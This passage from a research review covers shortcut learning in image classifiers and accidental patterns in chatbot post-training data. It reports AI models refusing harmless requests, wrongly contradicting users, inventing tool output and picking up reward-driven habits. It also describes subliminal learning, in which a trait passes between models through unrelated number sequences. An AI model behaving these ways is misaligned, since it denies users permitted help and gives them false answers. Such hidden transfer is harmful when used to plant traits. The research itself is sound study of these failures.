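| MobileNetV3 (large) | 25.4% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.1% | 80.1% |
| RegNetX-16GF | 48.7% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 66.1% | 93.1% |

Both sets of weights come from training on ImageNet, so the correlation between firefighters and fire trucks was the same for both. As with the learning rate on Colored MNIST, the training procedure seems to have changed how much the networks relied on the correlation. This comparison is less controlled than the one on Colored MNIST because the newer recipes changed many settings at once. The results for these networks also include only their accuracy, not how often they answered "fire truck".

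Extensive pretraining does not guarantee protection against spurious cues. The most robust networks were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, but so was the CLIP classifier, which did worse than almost every other model. This may be because Păduraru and colleagues chose the cue from that classifier's weights.

The shrimp pictures are harder to interpret because some classifiers had trouble with the Bernese mountain dogs even without shrimp, and a few recognised more of them with shrimp than without. One large RegNet recognised 54.4% of the dogs without shrimp and 67.8% with shrimp.

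### Searching the data or the mistakes instead

Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE with two data-based methods and one error-based method. All four produce words, which makes their results easier to compare.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite the CLIP embedding of an image as a sum of a few words. Their vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after some filtering, from a large collection of image captions. For an image embedding $z$, SpLiCE looks for the smallest set of words that comes close enough:

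$$\min_{w \ge 0} \|w\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle z, \sigma(Cw)\rangle \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The columns of $C$ are the embeddings of the vocabulary, $w$ holds the weight of each word, and $\|w\|_0$ counts the nonzero weights. The function $\sigma$ rescales the sum to length 1, and $\epsilon$ sets how much error is acceptable. The weights cannot be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Typical descriptions use 10 to 30 words.

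A researcher can then look for words that are common in one class but not in the others. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Bhalla and colleagues found that the class "woman" was associated with the word "swimwear", because many of its photographs show women in swimwear. This is a finding about the dataset, since SpLiCE does not involve a classifier trained on it.

In Lg, the other data-based method (Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki, 2024), a language model uses image captions to propose concepts that might be associated with each class, and CLIP then scores how specific each concept is to that class. Păduraru and colleagues note that both methods can overlook rare cues because they average over many images.

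The error-based method is B2T (Bias-to-Text), from Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It captions the validation images of a class that a classifier got wrong and extracts common keywords from the captions. To check that a keyword $a$ is typical of the errors and not of the class in general, it computes

$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

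where each term is the average CLIP similarity between the keyword and a set of images. For waterbirds, "bird" scores close to zero because it fits both sets equally well, while "bamboo" scores high because the classifier often failed on waterbirds in front of bamboo. The keyword usually names the opposite of the cue that the class depends on. Here the classifier expects waterbirds to appear with water, and bamboo is what it finds instead.

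In ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found the keyword "flower" among misclassified images of ants, because the classifier tended to mistake ants on flowers for bees. They also found many images of bees mislabeled "fly" in the dataset. A keyword among the errors may therefore result from bad labels rather than a shortcut.

| Method | What it takes in | What it flags | What it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
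| SpLiCE | Labelled images | Words more common in one class than in others | Whether a model uses the cue; cues outside its vocabulary |
| Lg | Labelled images and their captions | Concepts specific to one class | Whether a model uses the cue; cues that the captions omit |
| B2T | A classifier's answers on labelled validation images, with captions | Words more typical of the errors than of the correct answers | Shortcuts that cause no errors on those images |
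| BEE | Labelled training images, their captions and a linear probe's weights | Phrases closer to one class's weights than to another's | Cues that the captions or embeddings omit |

The last row describes a substantial restriction. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave out many details and that CLIP's embeddings can lose pixel-level cues. BEE would therefore probably miss the noise patterns and altered pixels that networks can learn from very few examples.

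The candidate phrases limit BEE on text too. BEE's list for offensive comments in CivilComments has seven entries, including "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate". None of them names an identity group, although UNMASK showed that BERT and RoBERTa relied on patterns with identity terms in that dataset. The two results are compatible because BEE examined a different model, but a short list from BEE is not evidence that a classifier has few shortcuts.

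To compare the lists of phrases, Păduraru and colleagues added them to the class names that CLIP uses when it classifies images without further training. They gave each class several descriptions, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and counted only the best match. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 46.1% with Lg's phrases, 48.1% with B2T's and 50.3% with BEE's. When they gave each class only the phrases that BEE had linked to it, so that the descriptions always placed waterbirds near water, accuracy fell to 16.7%.

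The differences between the methods are small, and the test used CLIP alone as the classifier. The results show that the lists contain useful descriptions of backgrounds, but not that a trained classifier relied on those backgrounds.

### Blond hair and the word "man"

A model trained on CelebA seems not to have learned a correlation in the data. The task is to decide whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. For the blond class, Lg lists "actress", "model" and "woman long hair". SpLiCE also lists "actress", along with less plausible words such as "beard" and "turban". BEE lists nothing, which Păduraru and colleagues consider the right answer because, in their view, feminine features do not push the model towards either class.

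For the other class, however, BEE's list includes "man", "actor" and "hat". Because there are only two classes, if "man" makes the classifier favour "not blond", it also makes it less likely to answer "blond". An appendix to the BEE paper proves that the corresponding scores are equal. Kim and colleagues found the same cue in a classifier's errors, where "man" was a keyword for blond people labelled as not blond. BEE's empty list therefore doesn't mean that the classifier ignores gender when it identifies blond hair.

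It may not even mean that feminine words have no effect. In the list for "not blond", "man" scores 0.123, but "person" scores 0.125, "large" 0.123 and "close" 0.121. Words unrelated to hair or gender score about as high as "man", which suggests that many phrases lean towards "not blond" whatever they mean. This is possibly because CLIP places images and texts in somewhat different regions of its embedding space. BEE trains its weights only on images, so nothing ensures that a neutral text is equally similar to both classes.

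Suppose that "person" is more similar to the weights for "not blond" than to those for "blond" by 0.12, while for "woman" the difference is only 0.05. Compared with a neutral word, "woman" then favours "blond". But its score for "blond" is zero, because the formula depends only on which class the word is more similar to. Subtracting the average difference in similarity across all the phrases would correct for this. Păduraru and colleagues tried a related correction, moving the embeddings to close the gap between images and texts, but they report only that the phrases then worked slightly less well in the test with CLIP.

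Neither the BEE paper nor *WASP* directly compares how strongly a concept correlates with a class to the weight the classifier learned for it. Both give scores for the concepts but no odds ratios or similar statistics from the training data. The evidence that BEE separates learned correlations from unlearned ones is therefore indirect, and what looks like the best example, CelebA, is doubtful. A better test would count how often each phrase occurs in the captions of each class, then edit photographs and measure how the classifier responds.

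### Training without any counterexamples

To test BEE where error-based methods cannot work, Păduraru and colleagues removed all the counterexamples from three datasets. In Waterbirds, for example, this left only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They trained a linear probe on the remaining examples, then corrected the probe using the phrases it had learned.

The correction adds a penalty to the loss for each phrase that BEE flagged:

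$$\text{penalty} = \tau^2 \cdot \frac{(a_1-\bar{a})^2 + \dots + (a_N-\bar{a})^2}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the similarities between the phrase and the weights of each class, $\bar{a}$ is their average, and $\tau$ is a constant from CLIP that scales up small differences. If "forest" has a similarity of 0.10 to "landbird" and 0.02 to "waterbird", the penalty pushes both similarities towards their average, 0.06. Once they are equal, "forest" no longer favours either class.

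The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data that include the missing combinations.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Extra weight on the worst-performing group | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty with random phrases unrelated to the classes | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty with Lg's phrases | 50.4% | 8.3% | Not tested |
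| Penalty with BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

Giving extra weight to the worst-performing group did not help, because the groups that needed it were missing from the training set. On Waterbirds, BEE's phrases raised accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. Lg's phrases, found by searching the data without examining the classifier, raised it by about 7. Random phrases from the same captions raised it by about 3, perhaps because some also described backgrounds.

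On CelebA the method essentially failed. Its gain of 0.8 points was within the variation between runs, and the probe still misclassified about nine out of ten people in the worst group. The penalty acts only on the embeddings of phrases, so if these poorly capture how CLIP represents gender in photographs, the probe can keep the penalty low and still use gender.

When two cues always agree in the training data, the data cannot show which one is right. BEE can still succeed on Waterbirds because it gets the missing information from language. The trained weights encode both bird and forest cues, and the filter removes phrases about birds because the class names identify birds as the subject of the task. For a task in which no one can name the core cue, such as diagnosis from subtle patterns in a scan, the filter would have little basis for choosing which phrases to remove.

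BEE also examines a linear probe on fixed embeddings, which is simpler than the networks most developers train. A probe can only reweight what CLIP already represents, while full training can change which cues are easy to extract. Păduraru and colleagues report that the spurious features they found persisted after full fine-tuning, and the firemen cue also misled networks unrelated to CLIP. These results are evidence that fully trained networks can learn the cues BEE finds, but they don't show how many other cues such networks would learn.

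### Measuring how easily a network can detect a cue

A data-based search can also account for availability by measuring both how strongly a cue correlates with the label and how well a network can detect it. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for medical images in *Data AUDIT*, where they call these properties utility and detectability.

The utility of an attribute $A$ is its mutual information with the label $Y$:

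$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that half of a set of skin photographs show a malignant lesion, and that a ruler appears in 80% of the malignant cases and 20% of the benign ones. The uncertainty about the label is 1 bit before we know whether a ruler is present and 0.72 bits after, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 bits.

To estimate detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They then measure how much its prediction $\hat A$ reveals about the true attribute among images with the same label:

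$$CMI(\hat A;A\mid Y) = H(\hat A\mid Y) - H(\hat A\mid A,Y)$$

Pavlak and colleagues showed why the comparison has to stay within one label by testing an artifact that did not exist. They left the images unchanged but randomly marked some as having the artifact, more often if the lesion was malignant. Networks predicted these marks well above chance because they could recognise malignant lesions and use that to guess the marks. Within each label their predictions were no better than chance, so the measure correctly detected no artifact.

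Next, Pavlak and colleagues added real artifacts, such as noise or image compression, to a collection of 7,387 skin images and trained networks to recognise malignant lesions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. The artifact had been correlated with malignancy in training, and they measured a network's reliance on it as the drop in AUC when it appeared in every benign test image and no malignant one.

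For a clearly visible artifact, a stronger correlation led to a larger drop in AUC, which eventually fell below the 50% expected from guessing. So correlation predicts reliance when detectability stays the same. Among artifacts with equal utility, those that were easier to detect caused larger drops. The rank correlation between detectability and drop size was 0.72 to 0.80 at each of five levels of utility, so ranking artifacts by detectability would order roughly 86% to 90% of pairs correctly. Light compression, which the method classified as undetectable, had almost no effect even when it correlated with malignancy.

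Pavlak and colleagues provide more direct evidence than a comparison of word lists, because they controlled the correlation and measured reliance on altered images. They used a ResNet-18 to estimate detectability and a Swin Transformer for the diagnosis, so the predictions carried over from one architecture to another.

But their measure cannot rank cues that are all easy to detect. For random noise, detectability was at or near its maximum at every strength from 0.05 to 0.5 and fell sharply only below 0.05. Hermann and colleagues found that amplifying a cue could increase a network's reliance on it even when the network could already extract the cue. Detectability may therefore help rule out cues that a network cannot use, but it is less suited to predicting which of two easily detected cues will dominate.

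The method also needs a label for every attribute, so it can't discover a cue that no one has recorded. Among the recorded attributes of the skin images, it gave the highest priority to the source of the picture, followed by skin type, rulers and ink marks. The source is similar to the hospital cue in the pneumonia scans. For these natural attributes, Pavlak and colleagues measured utility and detectability but not how much a trained classifier relied on them.

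### Attribution maps and visible watermarks

Another way to examine a trained image classifier is an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the classifier's answer. In a well-known example from 2019, the map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Researchers took this as evidence that such maps can reveal shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation by controlling whether the watermark predicted the label.

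They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three datasets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. It appeared on half of each in the second and on none in the third. They trained convolutional networks on each dataset and tested them on all three. The table gives AUC.

| Training data | Tested with watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
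|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first group of networks, unlike the second, had clearly learned the shortcut, since their performance dropped by 13 points when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. If attribution maps reflect what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group.

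All five attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted the watermark for both groups of networks. When a test image had a watermark, the pixels in that area received about twice the average importance, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the label during training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarked images.

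The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. The researchers also reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained new networks. These classified the images about as well as before. For networks trained on either watermarked dataset, three of the five methods now assigned less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The pictures looked the same, so this change must come from the numerical coding.

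The maps can reasonably assign some importance to the watermark even when it doesn't predict the label, because a network may need to recognise the watermark to ignore it or to subtract it from the animal underneath. The study also used only one type of network and each method's default settings. The difference between the first two groups was small but consistent, so the maps contain some information about what a network learned, but too little to identify a shortcut from a single network's map.

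BEE's scores could be misleading because they depend on similarity in CLIP's space. A phrase may score high for a class because CLIP already associated it with the class name, whether or not the probe learned that cue from ImageNet. Attribution maps, which BEE does not use, have a similar problem with watermarks, whose visible edges stand out even if the network has not learned to use them. The same kind of control would help with BEE. A second probe could be trained on images in which firefighters appear equally often with every class. If it still gave "firefighter" a high score for "fire truck", the score would reflect CLIP's pretraining more than anything the first probe had learned from ImageNet.

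## Chatbot post-training: accidental patterns in mixed datasets

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, while a chatbot can respond to a prompt with code, a refusal, a correction, sympathy or almost anything else. It has to learn which kind of response suits which prompt, and its training data also contain accidental cues about which kind to give.

### How joining datasets creates correlations

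Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. A common later stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the preferred one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well, such as correct answers to maths problems.

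Fine-tuning data usually combine many separately made datasets. One might teach coding, another arithmetic, and another when to refuse. Each has its own patterns of phrasing and format, which the model can learn to use as cues once the datasets are combined.

In a hypothetical example, a developer combines 10,000 coding prompts, all answered with code, with 90,000 general prompts, all answered in prose. Formal vocabulary appears in 30% of the coding prompts and 1% of the general ones.

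| | Answered with code | Answered in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary | 3,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary vocabulary | 7,000 | 89,100 |

In the combined data, 77% of the prompts with formal vocabulary get code, compared with 7% of the others, an odds ratio of about 42. Nobody planned this correlation, and checking the datasets one at a time would not uncover it, because all the responses within each dataset are of the same kind.

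Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, named the resulting failures after the separate chunks of data that cause them. They distinguish these failures from shortcut learning in classifiers, where the core cue is usually well defined. Post-training data show when a behaviour should occur but rarely include counterexamples that show when it should not.

In one of their examples, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In another, a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

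### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such failures systematically. It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the responses, so it works on commercial models whose weights and training data are private.

The user starts by describing a failure, such as telling people they are wrong when they are right. SURF then searches over attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt such as "The query is in Russian". A language model extracted these attributes from the training prompts of Tülu 3, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Each round of the search has four steps:

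1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts this way.
2. The model under test responds to each prompt.
3. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it matches the described failure. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and draws their attributes more often in the next round.

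The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of the retained prompts that have it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind prompt $j$, and $s_j$ is its score. If two retained prompts with scores of 90 and 80 both require a yes-or-no answer, that attribute has a weight of 170. An attribute of only one retained prompt with a score of 34 has a weight of 34, so SURF draws it a fifth as often.

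The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search settles on different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel. The table gives the share of the final 75 results that showed the failure, for four commercial models from late 2025.

| Model | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs, such as distress | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
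|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |

These are rates among prompts that SURF selected because they caused failures, not rates in ordinary use. With typical settings, 15 searches of 5 to 15 rounds generate between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, of which SURF returns the worst 75. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means the searches found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, but it could still refuse very few of the harmless requests that people make.

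Low percentages are also hard to interpret, because a search can miss failures. On the fifth behaviour, unneeded mathematics, these four models scored between 0% and 8%. Murray and colleagues suggest that models may have learned better when to use mathematics, or that SURF is worse at finding this failure. Tülu 3 had the highest percentage of any model on three of the five behaviours. Its data may be worse, but the search also used attributes from Tülu 3's training prompts, which could have made its failures easier to find.

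The failures recurred when Murray and colleagues tested the prompts repeatedly. They took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version. Apart from the mathematics searches, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced it only slightly.

Researchers may be unable to identify the cue behind a failure even when they can reproduce it. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Writing the first number as 2.0 made no difference, while writing the second as 5.0 reduced the rate of "no" answers to 5%. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the syntax or format.

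Most of these tests left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much less common and harder to reproduce, though they did not disappear. So people who use Claude through Anthropic's app probably see fewer failures than the tests suggest.

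### Tracing a failure back to the training data

Tracing a failure to its source requires the training data, which the developers of the commercial models do not publish. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose developers released all its training data. The SFT stage alone uses about 940,000 examples.

Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), first prepares these data. For every example, a language model writes ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response. TURF converts each attribute into an embedding and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. Given a prompt and a faulty response, it then works backwards:

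1. One language model lists ten attributes of the response without knowing what was wrong with it. A second, which does know, picks the three most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that those training responses answered and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs.
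4. Among the attributes of the faulty prompt, it reports the one whose cluster has the highest count. Murray and colleagues call this the trigger.

The first language model must not be told about the failure, or it tends to write attributes such as "didn't follow instructions", which match nothing useful in the data. In one test, a user asked for a ten-word explanation of a sorting method with no code, and a model gave a long answer full of code. The cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits out of 1,000, while the cluster for Korean prompts had 3.

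A high count doesn't establish that an attribute is a strong cue, because the count reflects coverage, not precision. In the invented dataset, only 30% of the code responses follow a formal prompt, but 77% of formal prompts get code. Prompts with ordinary vocabulary precede 70% of the code responses because they are common throughout the dataset. TURF does not correct for how common an attribute is overall, so its output needs a further check.

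### What the tools found in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code for prompts that merely used elaborate language. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, with 831 hits out of 1,000. Word counts support this explanation, since "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data and 85% of these uses come from one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca.

Only 220 prompts, or 0.02% of the data, teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, yet the model sometimes claimed that Ai2 had also made other companies' language models. As with the rare marks that image classifiers learned, a tiny share of the data was enough to affect the model's behavior. Tülu 3 also refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search found several training examples in which the response declined to give technical details of that phone.

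In two further cases, Murray and colleagues added the suspected cue to ordinary test questions to test directly whether a model relies on it. The first involved LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. LaTeX appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but only 0.07% of prompts in the other maths datasets. About two-thirds (65%) of NuminaMath's responses use SymPy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these solutions it has to make up SymPy's output.

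The researchers added LaTeX formatting to questions from another maths collection without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the made-up results were often wrong. Surprisingly, the habit survived a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers. Perhaps the practice questions in that stage seldom contained the cue, so the reward had little chance to correct the habit.

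The second case involved prompts for extracting information from a text. In Tülu 3's data, these prompts often contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and a section headed "Context:", and they often ask for only a yes or no. Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions the same layout but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word without reasoning steps, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, gave answers of about the same length as before, with almost the same accuracy.

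The comparison with Qwen2 makes it unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder. But the two models' training differs in almost every way, so we can't tell from it which of Tülu 3's datasets was responsible. Both cases also matter for evaluation, because a benchmark score can depend on whether the questions resemble one of the training datasets.

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same SFT data. In tests of three patterns, all three versions had clearly learned them, though the smallest was the most consistently affected. The later training stages strengthened some patterns and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which.

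### Removing the examples or balancing them

To show that particular examples cause a failure, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model. Murray and colleagues did this for questions about inventions. Tülu 3's training data include CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response rejects the premise. After training, Tülu 3 also rejected true premises in questions of this format, denying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

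None of these 250 examples has a true premise, so two rules fit them equally well. A model can learn to reject false premises, which requires knowledge of history, or to reject the premise of any question of the form "When did X invent Y?", which requires only recognizing the wording.

The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples and different numbers of added questions with true premises and correct answers. Either removing the rejections or adding the true-premise questions, which are counterexamples to the rule based on wording, made the models less likely to reject true facts. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

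The effect of the 250 examples also depended on the rest of the data. When Murray and colleagues left out the CoCoNot dataset and again varied the number of invention examples, the models rejected true facts less often overall. The other CoCoNot prompts apparently make a model generally more likely to contradict people, which adds to the effect of the invention questions. A developer who tested the 250 examples in a different mix could therefore underestimate their harm in this one.

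Part of the cue that Tülu 3 learned seems to be that no conversation comes before the question. When the researchers placed other exchanges before a question about an invention, the model rejected fewer true facts, whatever those exchanges contained. The rate fell even when the assistant had rejected a premise in the earlier exchanges, though it fell less than when the assistant had answered helpfully. In training, the model had seen these questions only on their own.

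A second retraining experiment examined a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to two-part maths problems. More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and the phrase appears in 93% of responses to prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained without the phrase never produced it, so it did not come from Llama 3.1's original training. Adding more two-part problems without the phrase made it less frequent. The model had learned roughly how often to use the phrase rather than a fixed rule for using it.

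### Sentence structure as a cue to the topic

Murray and colleagues mostly studied cues to the kind of response a model gives, but accidental patterns can also affect which fact it gives. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link sentence structure to a topic. They described structure by syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, the template for "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

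The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 artificial examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own template. Facts linking a place to a country, for instance, always said that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. The researchers then asked for the same facts in several other ways. One test used the template of a different topic, another kept the original structure but replaced key words with their opposites, and a third paraphrased the sentence with a new structure.

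| Size of OLMo 2 | Original sentence | Template from another topic | Original structure, opposite words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% | 53% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 84% |

Reversing the meaning of key words barely affected accuracy, but using another topic's template roughly halved it. The largest model handled paraphrases much better than the smallest did, but it was no better with borrowed templates. The effect of structure was limited, though, since accuracy on the original topic fell to between 13% and 24% when the words were replaced with random ones of the same parts of speech.

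The design partly explains why structure mattered so much. The sentences were deliberately vague so that no word would reveal the topic. Their meaning gave little indication of which fact to supply, so the template was often the best cue. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on the template, but not that they would follow it over the meaning of a clearly worded question.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on two tasks from a collection of instructions in Tülu 3's training data. One task was classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo 2 was right 85% of the time with templates they classed as belonging to the task and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both. On the second task, natural language inference, OLMo 2 scored 61% and 46%.

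These gaps are weaker evidence than the first experiment. The researchers did not know exactly which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a template as belonging to the task if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign if it answered incorrectly. A model will usually do better on slight variations of prompts it got right than of prompts it got wrong, so some gap would appear even if sentence structure played no part. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the collection.

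### Starting from the behaviour or from the data

Murray and colleagues conclude that many surprising behaviours come from patterns that developers unintentionally put into the data. They find this reassuring because a developer can in principle fix a failure whose cause is known. The two retraining experiments strongly support their conclusion, and the tests with added LaTeX and altered layouts support it fairly well. For the commercial models, the explanation remains a guess because the training data are private.

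These cases are limited evidence because Murray and colleagues started with behaviour that a model had already displayed, then looked for a matching pattern in the data. With 25,000 clusters of prompt attributes, some pattern will seem to match almost any behaviour, and TURF always reports whichever attribute has the most hits. They don't say how often TURF failed to find a convincing cause, and they didn't count the equally strong patterns in Tülu 3's data that had no effect on the model. In natural language inference, BERT and RoBERTa made no measurable use of some strongly associated word patterns, and the same is probably true of many patterns in Tülu 3's data. Developers can't use explanations found after the fact to decide which patterns to remove before training.

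Accidental patterns can also come from the reward rather than the example responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality was higher for responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other responses to the same problem.

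The reward applied only when the prompt requested the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that request. OpenAI suspects that the model's own responses then entered later fine-tuning data and reinforced the habit. People could find this cause too, but only if they had access to the reward signal, and only after users and staff had noticed the goblins. The habit spread beyond the setting that produced it, whereas Tülu 3 tied its behaviours too closely to a format.

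A search that starts from the data can find some of the same patterns. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) converts text into features of a language model's internal activations, each corresponding to a recognisable concept. It uses these features to look for correlations in Tülu 3's data, and traces the phrase "I hope it is correct" to specially formatted maths prompts.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used similar features to compare the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, an open dataset for preference training. Before training a Llama 3.1 model on the dataset, they predicted which concepts it would express more or less often afterwards. They then trained the model with DPO and measured the changes. For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2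 = 0.9$). They also predicted that the model would comply with more unsafe requests, and its score on a safety test fell.

For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, such as flattering agreement with speculative physics, $R^2$ was only 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt made up about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that groups this small often have no noticeable effect on behaviour. Yet Tülu 3's 220 identity prompts were an even smaller share and did have a noticeable effect. Developers therefore can't use size alone to identify which small groups matter, and several of Tülu 3's failures came from small groups.

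Reading the examples is even less reliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets whose side effects ranged from fairly predictable to surprising. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86% of trials.

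## Training data whose effects cannot be seen in its examples

The patterns in Tülu 3's data went unnoticed at first, but anyone who searched for the right phrase could find them. Other datasets change a model in ways that a reader could not see in the examples, even if they knew what the change was.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their procedure:

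1. A system prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these answers. The student never receives the prompt about cats.
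5. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the answers that mention cats.

With wolves in place of cats, Qwen2.5-7B named the animal in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers and in up to 50.4% afterward. That was with Qwen's default system prompt, which includes the model's name and maker. When Nief and colleagues used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%. Some animals, including dolphins, did not transfer at all.

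Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues also tried to detect the trait in the numbers by asking language models to judge the data and by giving models the data as examples in a prompt, but neither method identified it. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect. Since shuffling doesn't change how often each number occurs, those frequencies alone cannot explain what the student learns.

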